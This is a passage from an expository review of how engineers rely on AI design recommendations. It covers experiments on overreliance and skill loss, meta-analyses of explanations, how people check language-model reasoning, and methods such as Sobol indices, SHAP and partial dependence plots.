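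One explanation is bias against anything that looks odd. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the pictures may contain information the simulator misses, such as how easy a drone is to service, how much it vibrates or how it copes with a crosswind. This second explanation is quite plausible because the instructions warned participants that the designs might not work in real life and told them to consider factors the AI might not have simulated. One job required steady flight in crosswinds, which the performance data did not cover. A student who followed the instructions and rejected a strange-looking drone could lose marks for it.

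The scoring is also debatable for the largest set. It gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift and effective lift, which is maximum lift minus the drone's own mass, so lift counted almost twice. The winning drone cost $1,584 and could lift 241 kg, while a conventional drone that became popular once people saw the pictures cost $806 and could lift 154 kg. A buyer might reasonably prefer the cheaper one. But in the two-drone comparison, the odd-looking drone was better on hover time, lift and cost, so only something outside the data could justify rejecting it.

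The students' comments support both explanations. One ruled out asymmetrical drones because symmetry seemed important for hover time, a belief that could have been checked against the hover times in the data. Another expected asymmetrical drones to need special parts and cost more to maintain, a real concern that the figures left out. Building and flying the drones would show which concerns were justified, but the study relied on simulation. The participants also seem to have seen the pictures first, then the data, then both, so the order may have influenced the results.

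Xu and colleagues suggest that design tools could show numbers before pictures. That might reduce bias, but it would not address the doubts of the student who questioned whether the drone with the best figures would work. A note on whether the simulator had included gusts, and why the propellers were where they were, would give that student something to check.

### Design teams and confidence

Earlier studies at Carnegie Mellon University used trusses, frameworks of connected bars found in many bridges. In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave some teams help from a deep-learning AI, then abruptly changed the design problem. The AI improved weaker teams' early results but made strong teams perform worse before and after the change. The university's summary of this research, *Human & AI Hybrid Teams*, attributes the harm to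 mental overload and misplaced confidence.

The harm is not inevitable. In *Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022), teams with AI help performed better, adapted better to disruption and explored more of the possible designs. The effect evidently depends on the task, the tool and the team, so neither result supports a general rule.

An engineer who receives a suggestion without reasons has to judge it by the tool's record and her confidence in herself. Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan (2022), in *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?*, examined how well that confidence works as a guide, using data from an experiment with 100 mechanical engineering students. On each of 30 problems, a student chose the next change to a truss, saw the AI's suggestion, and then accepted it or chose something else. The student learned immediately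 whether the final choice was good. Over the first 20 problems, the AI was right 80% of the time for half of the students and 20% of the time for the other half.

The students needed help, because their unaided choices were right only about a third of the time, averaging about −35 points over 20 problems worth plus or minus 5 each. When the AI was poor, less confident students tended to accept more of its suggestions, and confident students tended to get better final scores, but confidence was mostly not significantly related to skill at the task. When the AI was good, the better students were more confident, but confidence was not significantly related to how often they accepted its suggestions. These are correlations among about 50 people in each group, so they do not show that confidence caused the choices.

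People may also misread the reason for a bad result. Carnegie Mellon University reports that participants often blamed themselves for the AI's poor performance, lost confidence, and kept following bad advice. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) provides the data from a related experiment that used chess puzzles. Nandy and colleagues, summarising the two experiments, report that people who lost confidence in the chess task sometimes began to rely on poor suggestions, but in individual truss decisions low self-confidence went with accepting fewer suggestions. Confidence therefore does not predict reliance the same way in every task.

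The truss students were at least told after every choice whether it was a good one. An engineer who accepts a suggested bracket may wait years to learn whether that was a good decision, and if the bracket never fails, she may not find out that a better bracket was available.

### Would practising engineers do the same?

These experiments provide little evidence about experienced engineers. Only five of the 90 bracket participants described themselves as working professionals, and the drone and truss participants were all students. Experience might help an engineer notice an error that a student would miss, but it might also make her too quick to dismiss the software. In forecasting experiments that Nandy and colleagues cite, experts were less accurate than non-experts because they gave less weight to an algorithm's advice.

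The bracket participants also worked under different conditions from practising engineers. They received $10 for about half an hour, which gave them roughly a minute for each choice, and no aircraft depended on their answers. A practising engineer can run her own analysis or ask a colleague, and her name goes on the drawing. However, *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) warns that engineers may rely too heavily on AI when time or money is short, though this is an opinion, not an experimental result. Interviews with engineers in regulated industries, covered in a later section, give a better picture of working conditions in practice.

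The simulated AI's bad suggestions were probably too easy to catch. When it suggested the worse bracket, the graph beside the suggestion still showed the simulation results for both brackets, so a participant could find the error by reading the graph. Real tools can produce a wrong design and wrong supporting figures from the same faulty assumption, as the Sleipner A analysis did. Neither the bracket experiment nor the drone experiment tested whether engineers can catch that kind of error.

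### What engineers learn from the work

Receiving suggestions without reasons may also affect how well an engineer can judge later ones. The best evidence comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers, most of them freelance or professional developers, to learn Trio, an unfamiliar Python library. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

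The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks, with web search and written instructions. A random half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used, without AI.

According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 17%, although the reported difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill needed to check AI-written code. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in that group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

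The programmers without AI made more errors, a median of three compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that fixing these errors helped the programmers learn the library. If so, a tool that always gives a working answer removes some of the practice that would help its users notice a faulty one.

Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups:

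| How they used the assistant | People | Quiz score | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
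| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three groups averaged about 69%, close to the score of the programmers who had no AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations was therefore associated with avoiding the loss, but there is little sign that it helped people learn more than working without AI. The 86% score comes from only two people.

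Anthropic states that the analysis behind this table does not establish a causal link. The researchers did not assign people to these groups, and curious or able programmers may have asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. Asking a single question was also not enough for a high score. Of the 25 AI users whose recordings were available, 21 asked for an explanation at some point, so at least 8 of the 12 low scorers must have done so. The difference seems to have been whether they used the answers to do some of the work themselves.

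Later research on learning, mostly outside engineering, has produced similar findings, though AI help does not always reduce learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials. In one with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The gains came mainly from people who had asked for explanations of the ideas. People who had the assistant write for them lost the benefit once they had to work without it. A set of trials with 1,222 participants found that AI help improved immediate performance but harmed later unaided work, especially among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. In these trials too, participants chose how to use the tool.

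None of this research followed structural or mechanical engineers through the months of real work it takes to learn to judge a design. In the beam example, an engineer given no reasons could copy "58.1 mm" without learning that the tip's deflection determined the size.

A good design produced with an AI tool is also poor evidence of what the engineer has learned. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. They had performed better with the AI than they could alone. A firm that judges junior engineers by their AI-assisted designs could likewise overestimate their ability when it decides who is ready to check the tool's work.

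## Does adding an explanation lead to better decisions?

AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but adding an explanation brings little further improvement on average. The effect varies widely. Explanations have clearly helped in tasks where they let people check the answer quickly. In other tasks, they have often just made the advice more convincing, whether or not it was right. Almost all of the evidence comes from laypeople doing short tasks, not from engineers reviewing designs.

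### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 papers (XAI means explainable AI). In each study, people chose between set answers, and the outcome was the share they got right. Haag made two comparisons:

| Comparison | Participants | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
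| Explained AI advice against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI advice against unexplained AI advice | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means the average person with explained advice does better than about 70% of people without help. A difference of 0.09 means the average person with explained advice does better than about 54% of people with the advice alone, where 50% would mean no effect. The larger figure doesn't isolate the value of explanations, because it compares people who received both advice and an explanation with people who received neither.

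Even the pooled benefit of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from flaws such as unclear random assignment. The benefit of explanations over bare advice was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled figure falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Haag compared feature attributions, which show how much each input contributed to the output (0.11), similar examples (0.07), and counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to change to alter the output (−0.02). The bracket experiment, in which an example had no detectable effect, is consistent with these results. All three kinds are model explanations, not justifications of the kind an engineer would write for a beam. Haag's average is therefore much better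 evidence about model explanations than about justifications.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better performer of the two alone, by 0.23. Explanations did not significantly change either result.

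The person's own skill did matter. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, engineers who could produce a decent design themselves have the most to gain from a tool that proposes one.

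### Learning from outcomes

In most of these experiments, nobody told the participants whether their decisions were right. The typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session, without practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found only ten in which some participants learned the correct answer after each case.

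When people working with an AI had explanations and learned the outcomes, they did 0.3 standard deviations better than the better of human or AI alone. When they had explanations but didn't learn the outcomes, they did 0.31 standard deviations worse than that benchmark. Without explanations, learning the outcomes made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that an explanation helps only when people can find out, case by case, how far to trust the system.

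The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The positive figure depends on only 24 of the 370 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned people to see outcomes or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The figure of −0.31 compares people who had explanations with the better of human and AI alone, not with people who had unexplained advice, so it does not show that explanations do harm.

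The idea is still plausible, and it matters in engineering because feedback is slow. A firm could give its engineers feedback sooner by having them review old recommendations, with their explanations, for which it already has test results.

### Explanations and sources from language models

A language model usually explains its answer with a justification, an argument that the answer is right, even if that argument doesn't reflect how the model reached it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such arguments affect readers.

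They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. In a pilot, fewer than half of the respondents had answered each question correctly. Each participant then saw a response from a made-up model called Theta. The response could be right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links to sources. Every participant saw all eight combinations. The share who gave the same answer as the model was:

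| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Model wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. The model was right half the time, and participants' overall accuracy was 44.5% with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with sources.

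Explanations therefore raised both accuracy and overreliance. This can happen whenever a tool is right often enough, because agreeing with it more often produces more right answers than wrong ones. If the tool had been right only a quarter of the time, the same shifts in agreement would have lowered accuracy slightly. A firm that tests explanations on a reliable tool may see its engineers' scores rise even though the engineers have become no better at spotting bad recommendations.

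The benefit of sources also has limits. People still accepted 68% of the wrong answers, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Some treated the absence of links as a warning. The researchers had looked through the sources and found them real and relevant, which users can't assume with an ordinary chatbot.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil said yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways.

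Written explanations can also draw people away from better evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 non-experts decided whether to use an AI system's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the underlying documents on the same screen, and overwhelmingly named them as the most useful information. They consulted the documents less often when they also had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. An engineer given a fluent paragraph about a bracket might well check the stress results less often too.

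### Mistakes in visible reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether readers notice faults in the step-by-step reasoning that many language models now show with their answers. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers had started with sound reasoning and damaged most of it in one of three ways. They asked each participant whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

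| Reasoning shown | Share who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Necessary step missing | 39.4% |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% |

People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning. Omitted steps were the hardest error to notice and the most common in practice. Park and colleagues found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six current models.

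Moral judgements are an awkward test because readers can't look up the right answer and may think a missing step was too obvious to state. But omissions are as much a problem in engineering. A summary of the Hartford roof analysis could have been clear, consistent and accurate about everything it mentioned, and still omitted the fact that the model lacked the bracing bars.

The six AI models also caught missing steps less often than contradictions, so using another AI system as the checker does not remove the difficulty. When asked generally to find errors, the models caught 31% of the missing steps. When told which types of error to look for, they caught 79%, with the same rate of false alarms. When asked to look only for missing steps, they caught 90%, but they also objected to half of the sound reasoning. Park and colleagues did not test these instructions on people. If people respond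 similarly, an engineer would do better to check a rationale against a list of things it should cover than to read it through for mistakes.

Readers also reported fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident. When it used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% when it used words such as "might". These figures appear to include people who read sound reasoning, so part of the difference may be fewer false alarms. The effect was greatest, however, when steps were missing, which gave readers the fewest clues to an error. Confident wording did not raise agreement or reported trust.

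### When an explanation makes checking easier

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps when it reduces the work of checking the answer. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in five experiments with 731 people, mostly by having them solve mazes.

Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which one was real. It was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

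In small mazes, the highlighted path made no difference, because people could solve the maze about as easily as they could check the path. In the largest mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the suggestion. A written list of directions ("left, up, right") gave the same information but was tedious to use, and it worked no better than giving no explanation. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people saw this version.

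People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. The researchers had expected the highlighted path to help in medium-sized mazes too, but it didn't. They suggest that these mazes were still too easy.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) reviews earlier experiments and argues that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. The review lists 29 tasks. People with AI did better than either alone in all five tasks where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, AI advice with a confidence score and no explanation worked too. This pattern depends on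 Fok and Weld's own judgments about which explanations allowed verification, and a reader could dispute some of them.

They compare a good explanation to what computer scientists call a certificate, a solution that may take a very long time to find but that anyone can check quickly. Many engineering justifications are like this. A tool may evaluate thousands of shapes to design a bracket, but an engineer can check the final shape with one stress analysis.

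Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on the claim. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI recommends the nearest. A path to that exit proves that a person can reach it, but she also needs the shortest paths to the other two to check that it is the nearest. In the beam example, a calculation of stress and deflection would let the engineer check that the aluminium bar meets the specification. To check that it is also the lightest option, she would need the figures for steel.

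Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the engineer check the recommendation. If she is checking the design itself, the deflection calculation would be just as useful if the tool had found the bar by trial and error and worked out the calculation afterwards. But if she is checking which load the tool assumed, as in the earlier example of 100 recommendations, an unfaithful statement of that load makes the check worthless.

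*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues) found that feature-based explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones, seemingly the opposite of the maze result. The results probably differ because the explanations were so different. Anyone can see a path cross a wall, however large the maze. A list of the inputs that influenced a prediction helps a person only if she already knows roughly what the answer should be, and she doesn't know that on a hard problem.

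### When is a check worth the time?

Suppose an engineer takes 2 hours to check a recommendation, her checks catch 90% of errors, and each error she misses causes 40 hours of rework. If a share *p* of the recommendations is wrong, a check saves *p* × 0.9 × 40 hours of rework on average.

At an error rate of 20%, the check takes 2 hours and saves an expected 7.2, so it is well worth doing. It breaks even at an error rate of about 5.6%. At 2%, it saves an expected 43 minutes or so, and an engineer is sensible to skip it. An explanation would make the check worthwhile at that rate only if it cut the checking time to under 43 minutes without reducing the number of errors caught.

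The table shows the expected hours gained or lost per recommendation, after subtracting the time spent checking:

| Error rate | 2-hour check, catches 90% | 30-minute check, catches 90% | 30-minute check, catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +5.2 | +6.7 | +3.5 |
| 5% | −0.2 | +1.3 | +0.5 |
| 2% | −1.3 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The middle column shows what a good explanation should achieve. The right-hand column shows what may happen if an engineer reads a convincing explanation instead of running her own analysis. At an error rate of 20%, she saves an hour and a half on each check but is worse off overall because she misses more errors. She may not realise this, since she never sees the errors she misses.

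These calculations leave out the time needed to replace rejected designs, and the results depend heavily on how much time a missed error wastes. If a missed error wastes 4,000 hours instead of 40, the two-hour check saves 72 hours on average, even at an error rate of 2%. The engineer should then do the full check regardless of the explanation, which is valuable mainly if it helps her catch more errors.

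In practice, the engineer may not know the error rate, especially for a new tool or an unusual job. She may also have less reason to check than her firm would like if the check takes up her afternoon but the workshop has to do the rework. The maze participants' response to a larger bonus suggests that such incentives matter.

By the usual definition, an engineer overrelies on AI whenever she accepts a wrong recommendation, even if skipping the check was a reasonable policy. Fok and Weld think this makes appropriate reliance a matter of luck. They would instead ask whether she followed the AI when she could expect it to do better than she would. By that standard, she can rely on the tool appropriately and still accept a wrong design.

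### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation that a person would have rejected after careful thought. Researchers often explain it by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people seldom think carefully about each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general rule about when to follow the system. Some interfaces are designed to prevent this by making people think before they see the advice, as a later section covers.

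Making advice easier to check should solve much of the problem if people accept bad advice because checking takes too much effort, but they may not use even an easy check if they accept it out of habit or misplaced trust. The maze experiments favour the effort explanation, since people responded to both effort and pay. The effect of confident wording is harder to explain by effort, because writing "without doubt" doesn't make reasoning any harder to check, although readers may take it as a sign that errors are unlikely.

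An explanation may reduce bad decisions in one way and increase them in another. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and some of them saw which features had influenced its answer. Other things being equal, people who found the system more transparent less often gave up a correct first answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also tended to think the AI more competent and to hold it more responsible for the result, and people with those attitudes made that switch more often. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but only measured the attitudes, so the attitudes may not have caused the switching.

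### Do these results apply to engineers?

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices. Explanations and other measures meant to improve reliance helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Expertise alone may not change these results, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant.

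Engineers have one large advantage over laypeople, who can follow a path through a maze but can't tell whether a deflection formula suits a cantilever. An engineer can check the formula and also test the design independently with software. If Fok and Weld are right, a justification that includes loads, limits and calculations should help her far more than the explanations in Haag's studies helped their readers. The bracket experiment did not test this prediction.

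The error rates in these experiments are a reason for less optimism. Half of the answers in Kim's experiment were wrong, as were a fifth of those in the mazes, so participants had good reason to be suspicious and frequent chances to catch a mistake. A mature engineering tool might be wrong one time in fifty. At that rate, the checking account predicts that engineers will often skip the check when errors would do little harm, and that those who do check will rarely see an error to learn from. The remaining errors may also be the hardest to notice, such as a load case missing from the tool's analysis.

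The tasks also differed, because most participants could only accept an answer or choose another, while an engineer can change a design. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI worked better for creating something than for choosing between options. The gain for creative tasks was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

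Scoring only right answers also misses some benefits of explanations. An engineer would accept the aluminium bar whether or not she was told that deflection set its size, so an experiment that counted only correct acceptances would record no benefit. But knowing the reason would stop her from trimming the bar.

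## Which inputs drove the model's prediction?

An engineer can use a formula to see why the tip of the recommended beam sinks 5 mm. The deflection is 4*FL*³/(*Ea*⁴), where *F* is the load, *L* the beam's length, *E* the stiffness of the metal and *a* the side of its square cross-section. The side matters most because it appears to the fourth power. A surrogate model trained on simulations of the same beam might predict almost the same deflections, but nobody could find the fourth power among its thousands of parameters.

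Several methods identify which inputs drove a model's prediction by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. These methods explain the model's behavior, so an engineer still needs to check separately that the pattern they reveal is physically right.

### Sharing out the scatter

No finished beam matches its specification exactly, so its deflection will differ a little from the calculated value. Sobol indices divide that variation among the inputs. The first-order index of an input *Xᵢ*, for an output *Y*, is

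*Sᵢ* = Var(E[*Y* | *Xᵢ*]) / Var(*Y*)

To estimate an input's share of the output's variance, an analyst holds that input at one value, lets all the others vary, and averages the output. She repeats this at many values of the input, then divides the variance of those averages by the total variance of the output.

The total index also counts the effects that the input has in combination with others:

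*Tᵢ* = E[Var(*Y* | all inputs except *Xᵢ*)] / Var(*Y*)

If an input's total index is close to zero, the engineer can fix that input at a convenient value with almost no effect on the output. If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, the input's effect depends heavily on the other inputs. Estimating these indices can take thousands of simulation runs, so engineers often use a surrogate instead.

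For the beam, each input's contribution can be calculated by hand. A 1% increase in the side reduces the deflection by about 4%, so a 5% scatter in the side produces roughly a 20% scatter in the deflection. The same scatter in length produces 15%, and the same scatter in either load or stiffness produces 5%. Squaring these figures gives variances of 400, 225, 25 and 25, so the side accounts for 400 out of 675, or 59%, of the total variance.

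Equal scatter is unrealistic, however. A workshop can cut a bar to within a fraction of a percent, while the load may be little better than a guess. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the inputs vary independently:

| Input | Effect of a 1% increase on deflection | Equal scatter | Share of variance | Realistic scatter | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | −4% | 5% | 59% | 1% | 13% |
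| Length | +3% | 5% | 33% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Load | +1% | 5% | 4% | 10% | 79% |
| Stiffness | −1% | 5% | 4% | 3% | 7% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding. The hand calculation also ignores interactions, which account for about 2% of the variance in the equal-scatter case.)

The beam and the formula are the same in both cases, but the load's share of the variance rises from 4% to 79%. With equal scatter, an engineer who wanted a more predictable beam would machine the side more accurately, but with realistic scatter she would do better to learn more about the load. "Load accounts for 79% of the variation" is incomplete without the ranges behind it. Analysts exploring a design space often treat every value in it as equally likely, as Palar and colleagues describe. The resulting shares apply to the range of designs under consideration, and an engineer may learn little from them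 about one finished beam.

### Dividing up a single prediction

Sobol indices describe a whole range of designs and don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output. To explain one prediction, engineers most often use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP takes the difference between that prediction and a baseline, usually the model's average prediction, and divides it among the inputs. Lloyd Shapley devised the method of division in 1953 in game theory, to share winnings fairly among cooperating players.

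An engineer might want to explain why the model predicts a deflection of 10.97 mm for a bar with a 50 mm side under a load of 1,200 N, compared with 5.00 mm for the recommended beam, which is the baseline. If she changes the load first, it adds 1.00 mm, and the thinner side then adds 4.97 mm. If she changes the side first, it adds 4.14 mm, and the load then adds 1.83 mm. Neither order is more correct, so SHAP averages them and attributes 1.41 mm to the load and 4.56 mm to the side, which add up to the full 5.97 mm increase.

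With *m* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*m* − |*S*| − 1)! / *m*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is a set of inputs whose values are already known, |*S*| is the number of inputs in it, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction from those values alone. The sum covers every set that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

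A model normally can't make a prediction with some of its inputs missing, so SHAP software fills the gaps with values drawn from the data and averages the resulting predictions. The number of sets of inputs doubles with each new input, from 16 for the beam's four inputs to more than 10⁶³ for a model with 211. Software therefore samples the sets or, for models built from decision trees, uses a faster exact method.

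An example in *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) shows how much the averaging can hide. Lateral spreading happens when an earthquake makes wet soil behave like a liquid and the ground slides sideways, often toward a river. In the example, a model gives a site a risk score of 60 against a baseline of 50. Distance from the river contributes +25, the strength of the shaking −10 and groundwater depth −5. But the shaking lowers the score by 45 points when it is the first input added and raises it by 15 when it is the last. An engineer who sees only "−10" might conclude that this level of shaking slightly reduces the risk, when its effect depends almost entirely on the other two inputs.

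### Plotting the effect of one input

A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes. To find its value at a side of 50 mm, an analyst takes every case in the data, sets the side to 50 mm, leaves the other inputs alone, and averages the predictions:

PD(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*, other inputs of case *j*)

She then repeats this at 51 mm, 52 mm and so on. The plot shows direction and shape, which a variance share does not.

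The average can be badly misleading. Suppose half the bars in the data are aluminium and half are steel, which is three times as stiff. At a side of 52.5 mm, an aluminium bar sinks by 7.5 mm and a steel one by 2.5 mm. The average is 5 mm, so the plot seems to show that a bar this size just meets the limit, although the aluminium one exceeds it.

Individual conditional expectation curves show one line for each case instead of the average, which is particularly useful when an input has opposite effects in different cases. For example, adding mass to a machine's mounting reduces vibration if the machine runs above the mounting's natural frequency, and increases it if the machine runs below. An average over both kinds of machine could be nearly flat, so an engineer might conclude that mass doesn't matter.

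### Models that are readable by construction

Some models need none of these methods because people can read them directly. In a linear model, each coefficient is the effect of one input. A small decision tree is a list of if-then rules. An additive model has the form

*f*(*x*) = *β*₀ + Σ *fᵢ*(*xᵢ*) + Σ *fᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

where each *fᵢ* is a curve that an engineer can plot and inspect, and each optional *fᵢⱼ* is a surface for a pair of inputs. Symbolic regression goes further and searches for an equation that fits the data. On good data for the beam, it could recover 4*FL*³/(*Ea*⁴) itself.

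In the beam example, an additive model with no pair terms can't represent that extra load matters more on a thin bar. If the engineer takes logarithms first, though, the formula becomes a sum that the model can represent, and the four curves become straight lines with slopes of 1, 3, −1 and −4.

Readable models are often less accurate on complicated problems, but the loss can be small. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, trained several models on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. A set of 100 decision trees, whose combined effect nobody could follow by reading them, correctly predicted whether the ground had spread at 82.5% of the test sites. The best additive model was correct at 80.1%.

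Palar and colleagues recommend the simpler of two models when they perform about equally well. They also caution that a simple form doesn't guarantee simple behaviour, and that automated searches can produce equations too long for anyone to understand. Even Kumar's additive model had more than 4,000 steps in its four curves, plus six surfaces for pairs of inputs.

### Correlated inputs and impossible designs

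Most of these methods assume that the inputs vary independently. If the width and height of the beam's cross-section can differ, the deflection depends on the width to the first power and the height to the third. When only these two vary, independently and by the same percentage, the width accounts for 10% of the variance in deflection and the height for 90%.

Suppose one machine setting controls both the width and the height, so that they always change together. Anyone who knows one also knows the other, and can predict the deflection exactly. Each therefore has a first-order Sobol index of 100%, and the two add up to 200%. Each also has a total index of zero, because nothing is left to vary once the other is known. An engineer could conclude from the first-order indices that both dimensions are decisive, or from the total indices that neither matters.

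*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a remedy that applies Shapley's averaging to the variance. The resulting shares are never negative and always add up to 100%, even when inputs are correlated. In the example, they would be 50% each. These shares divide the variation fairly, but they hide that extra height stiffens a bar far more than extra width, so an engineer deciding which way to thicken the bar should not use them.

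Changing one input on its own can also create designs that could not exist. If a model's training data contains only aluminium and steel bars, a partial dependence plot for density will include predictions for a metal as light as aluminium and as stiff as steel. No such metal appears in the data, so the model's predictions for it are unreliable, and the plot averages them with the sound ones. SHAP has the same problem when it fills in missing inputs independently.

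Accumulated local effects plots reduce the problem. The analyst divides an input's range into short intervals, measures how the prediction changes across each interval using only the cases that fall within it, and adds up the changes. This keeps the combinations of inputs close to real ones, but the method has no cases to use where the data has a gap, as it does between aluminium and steel.

According to Palar and colleagues, correlated inputs are seldom a problem in design exploration, where the engineer decides which designs to simulate. They are more common in measured data. In records of concrete mixes, for example, a mix with more slag usually has less cement, because slag replaces cement.

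### When explanations disagree

Two methods can rank the inputs differently because they measure different things. A 1% change in the side of the beam has the largest effect on the prediction, while the load accounts for the largest share of the variance under realistic scatter. Both rankings are correct, so an engineer needs to know which one she is looking at.

Disagreement between models is more serious. Equally accurate models of the same data can work in different ways, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. *Beyond development* (2024) gives an example from structural engineering. Two types of model predicted drift, a measure of sideways movement, partly from the amount of transverse reinforcement, the steel that wraps around the main bars. SHAP plots showed that more of this steel increased the predicted drift in one model, but reduced it in the other once the amount was large.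 The plots may have described both models accurately, but at least one model must have represented the steel's effect incorrectly over that range. An engineer who had trained only one of the models would not have seen the disagreement.

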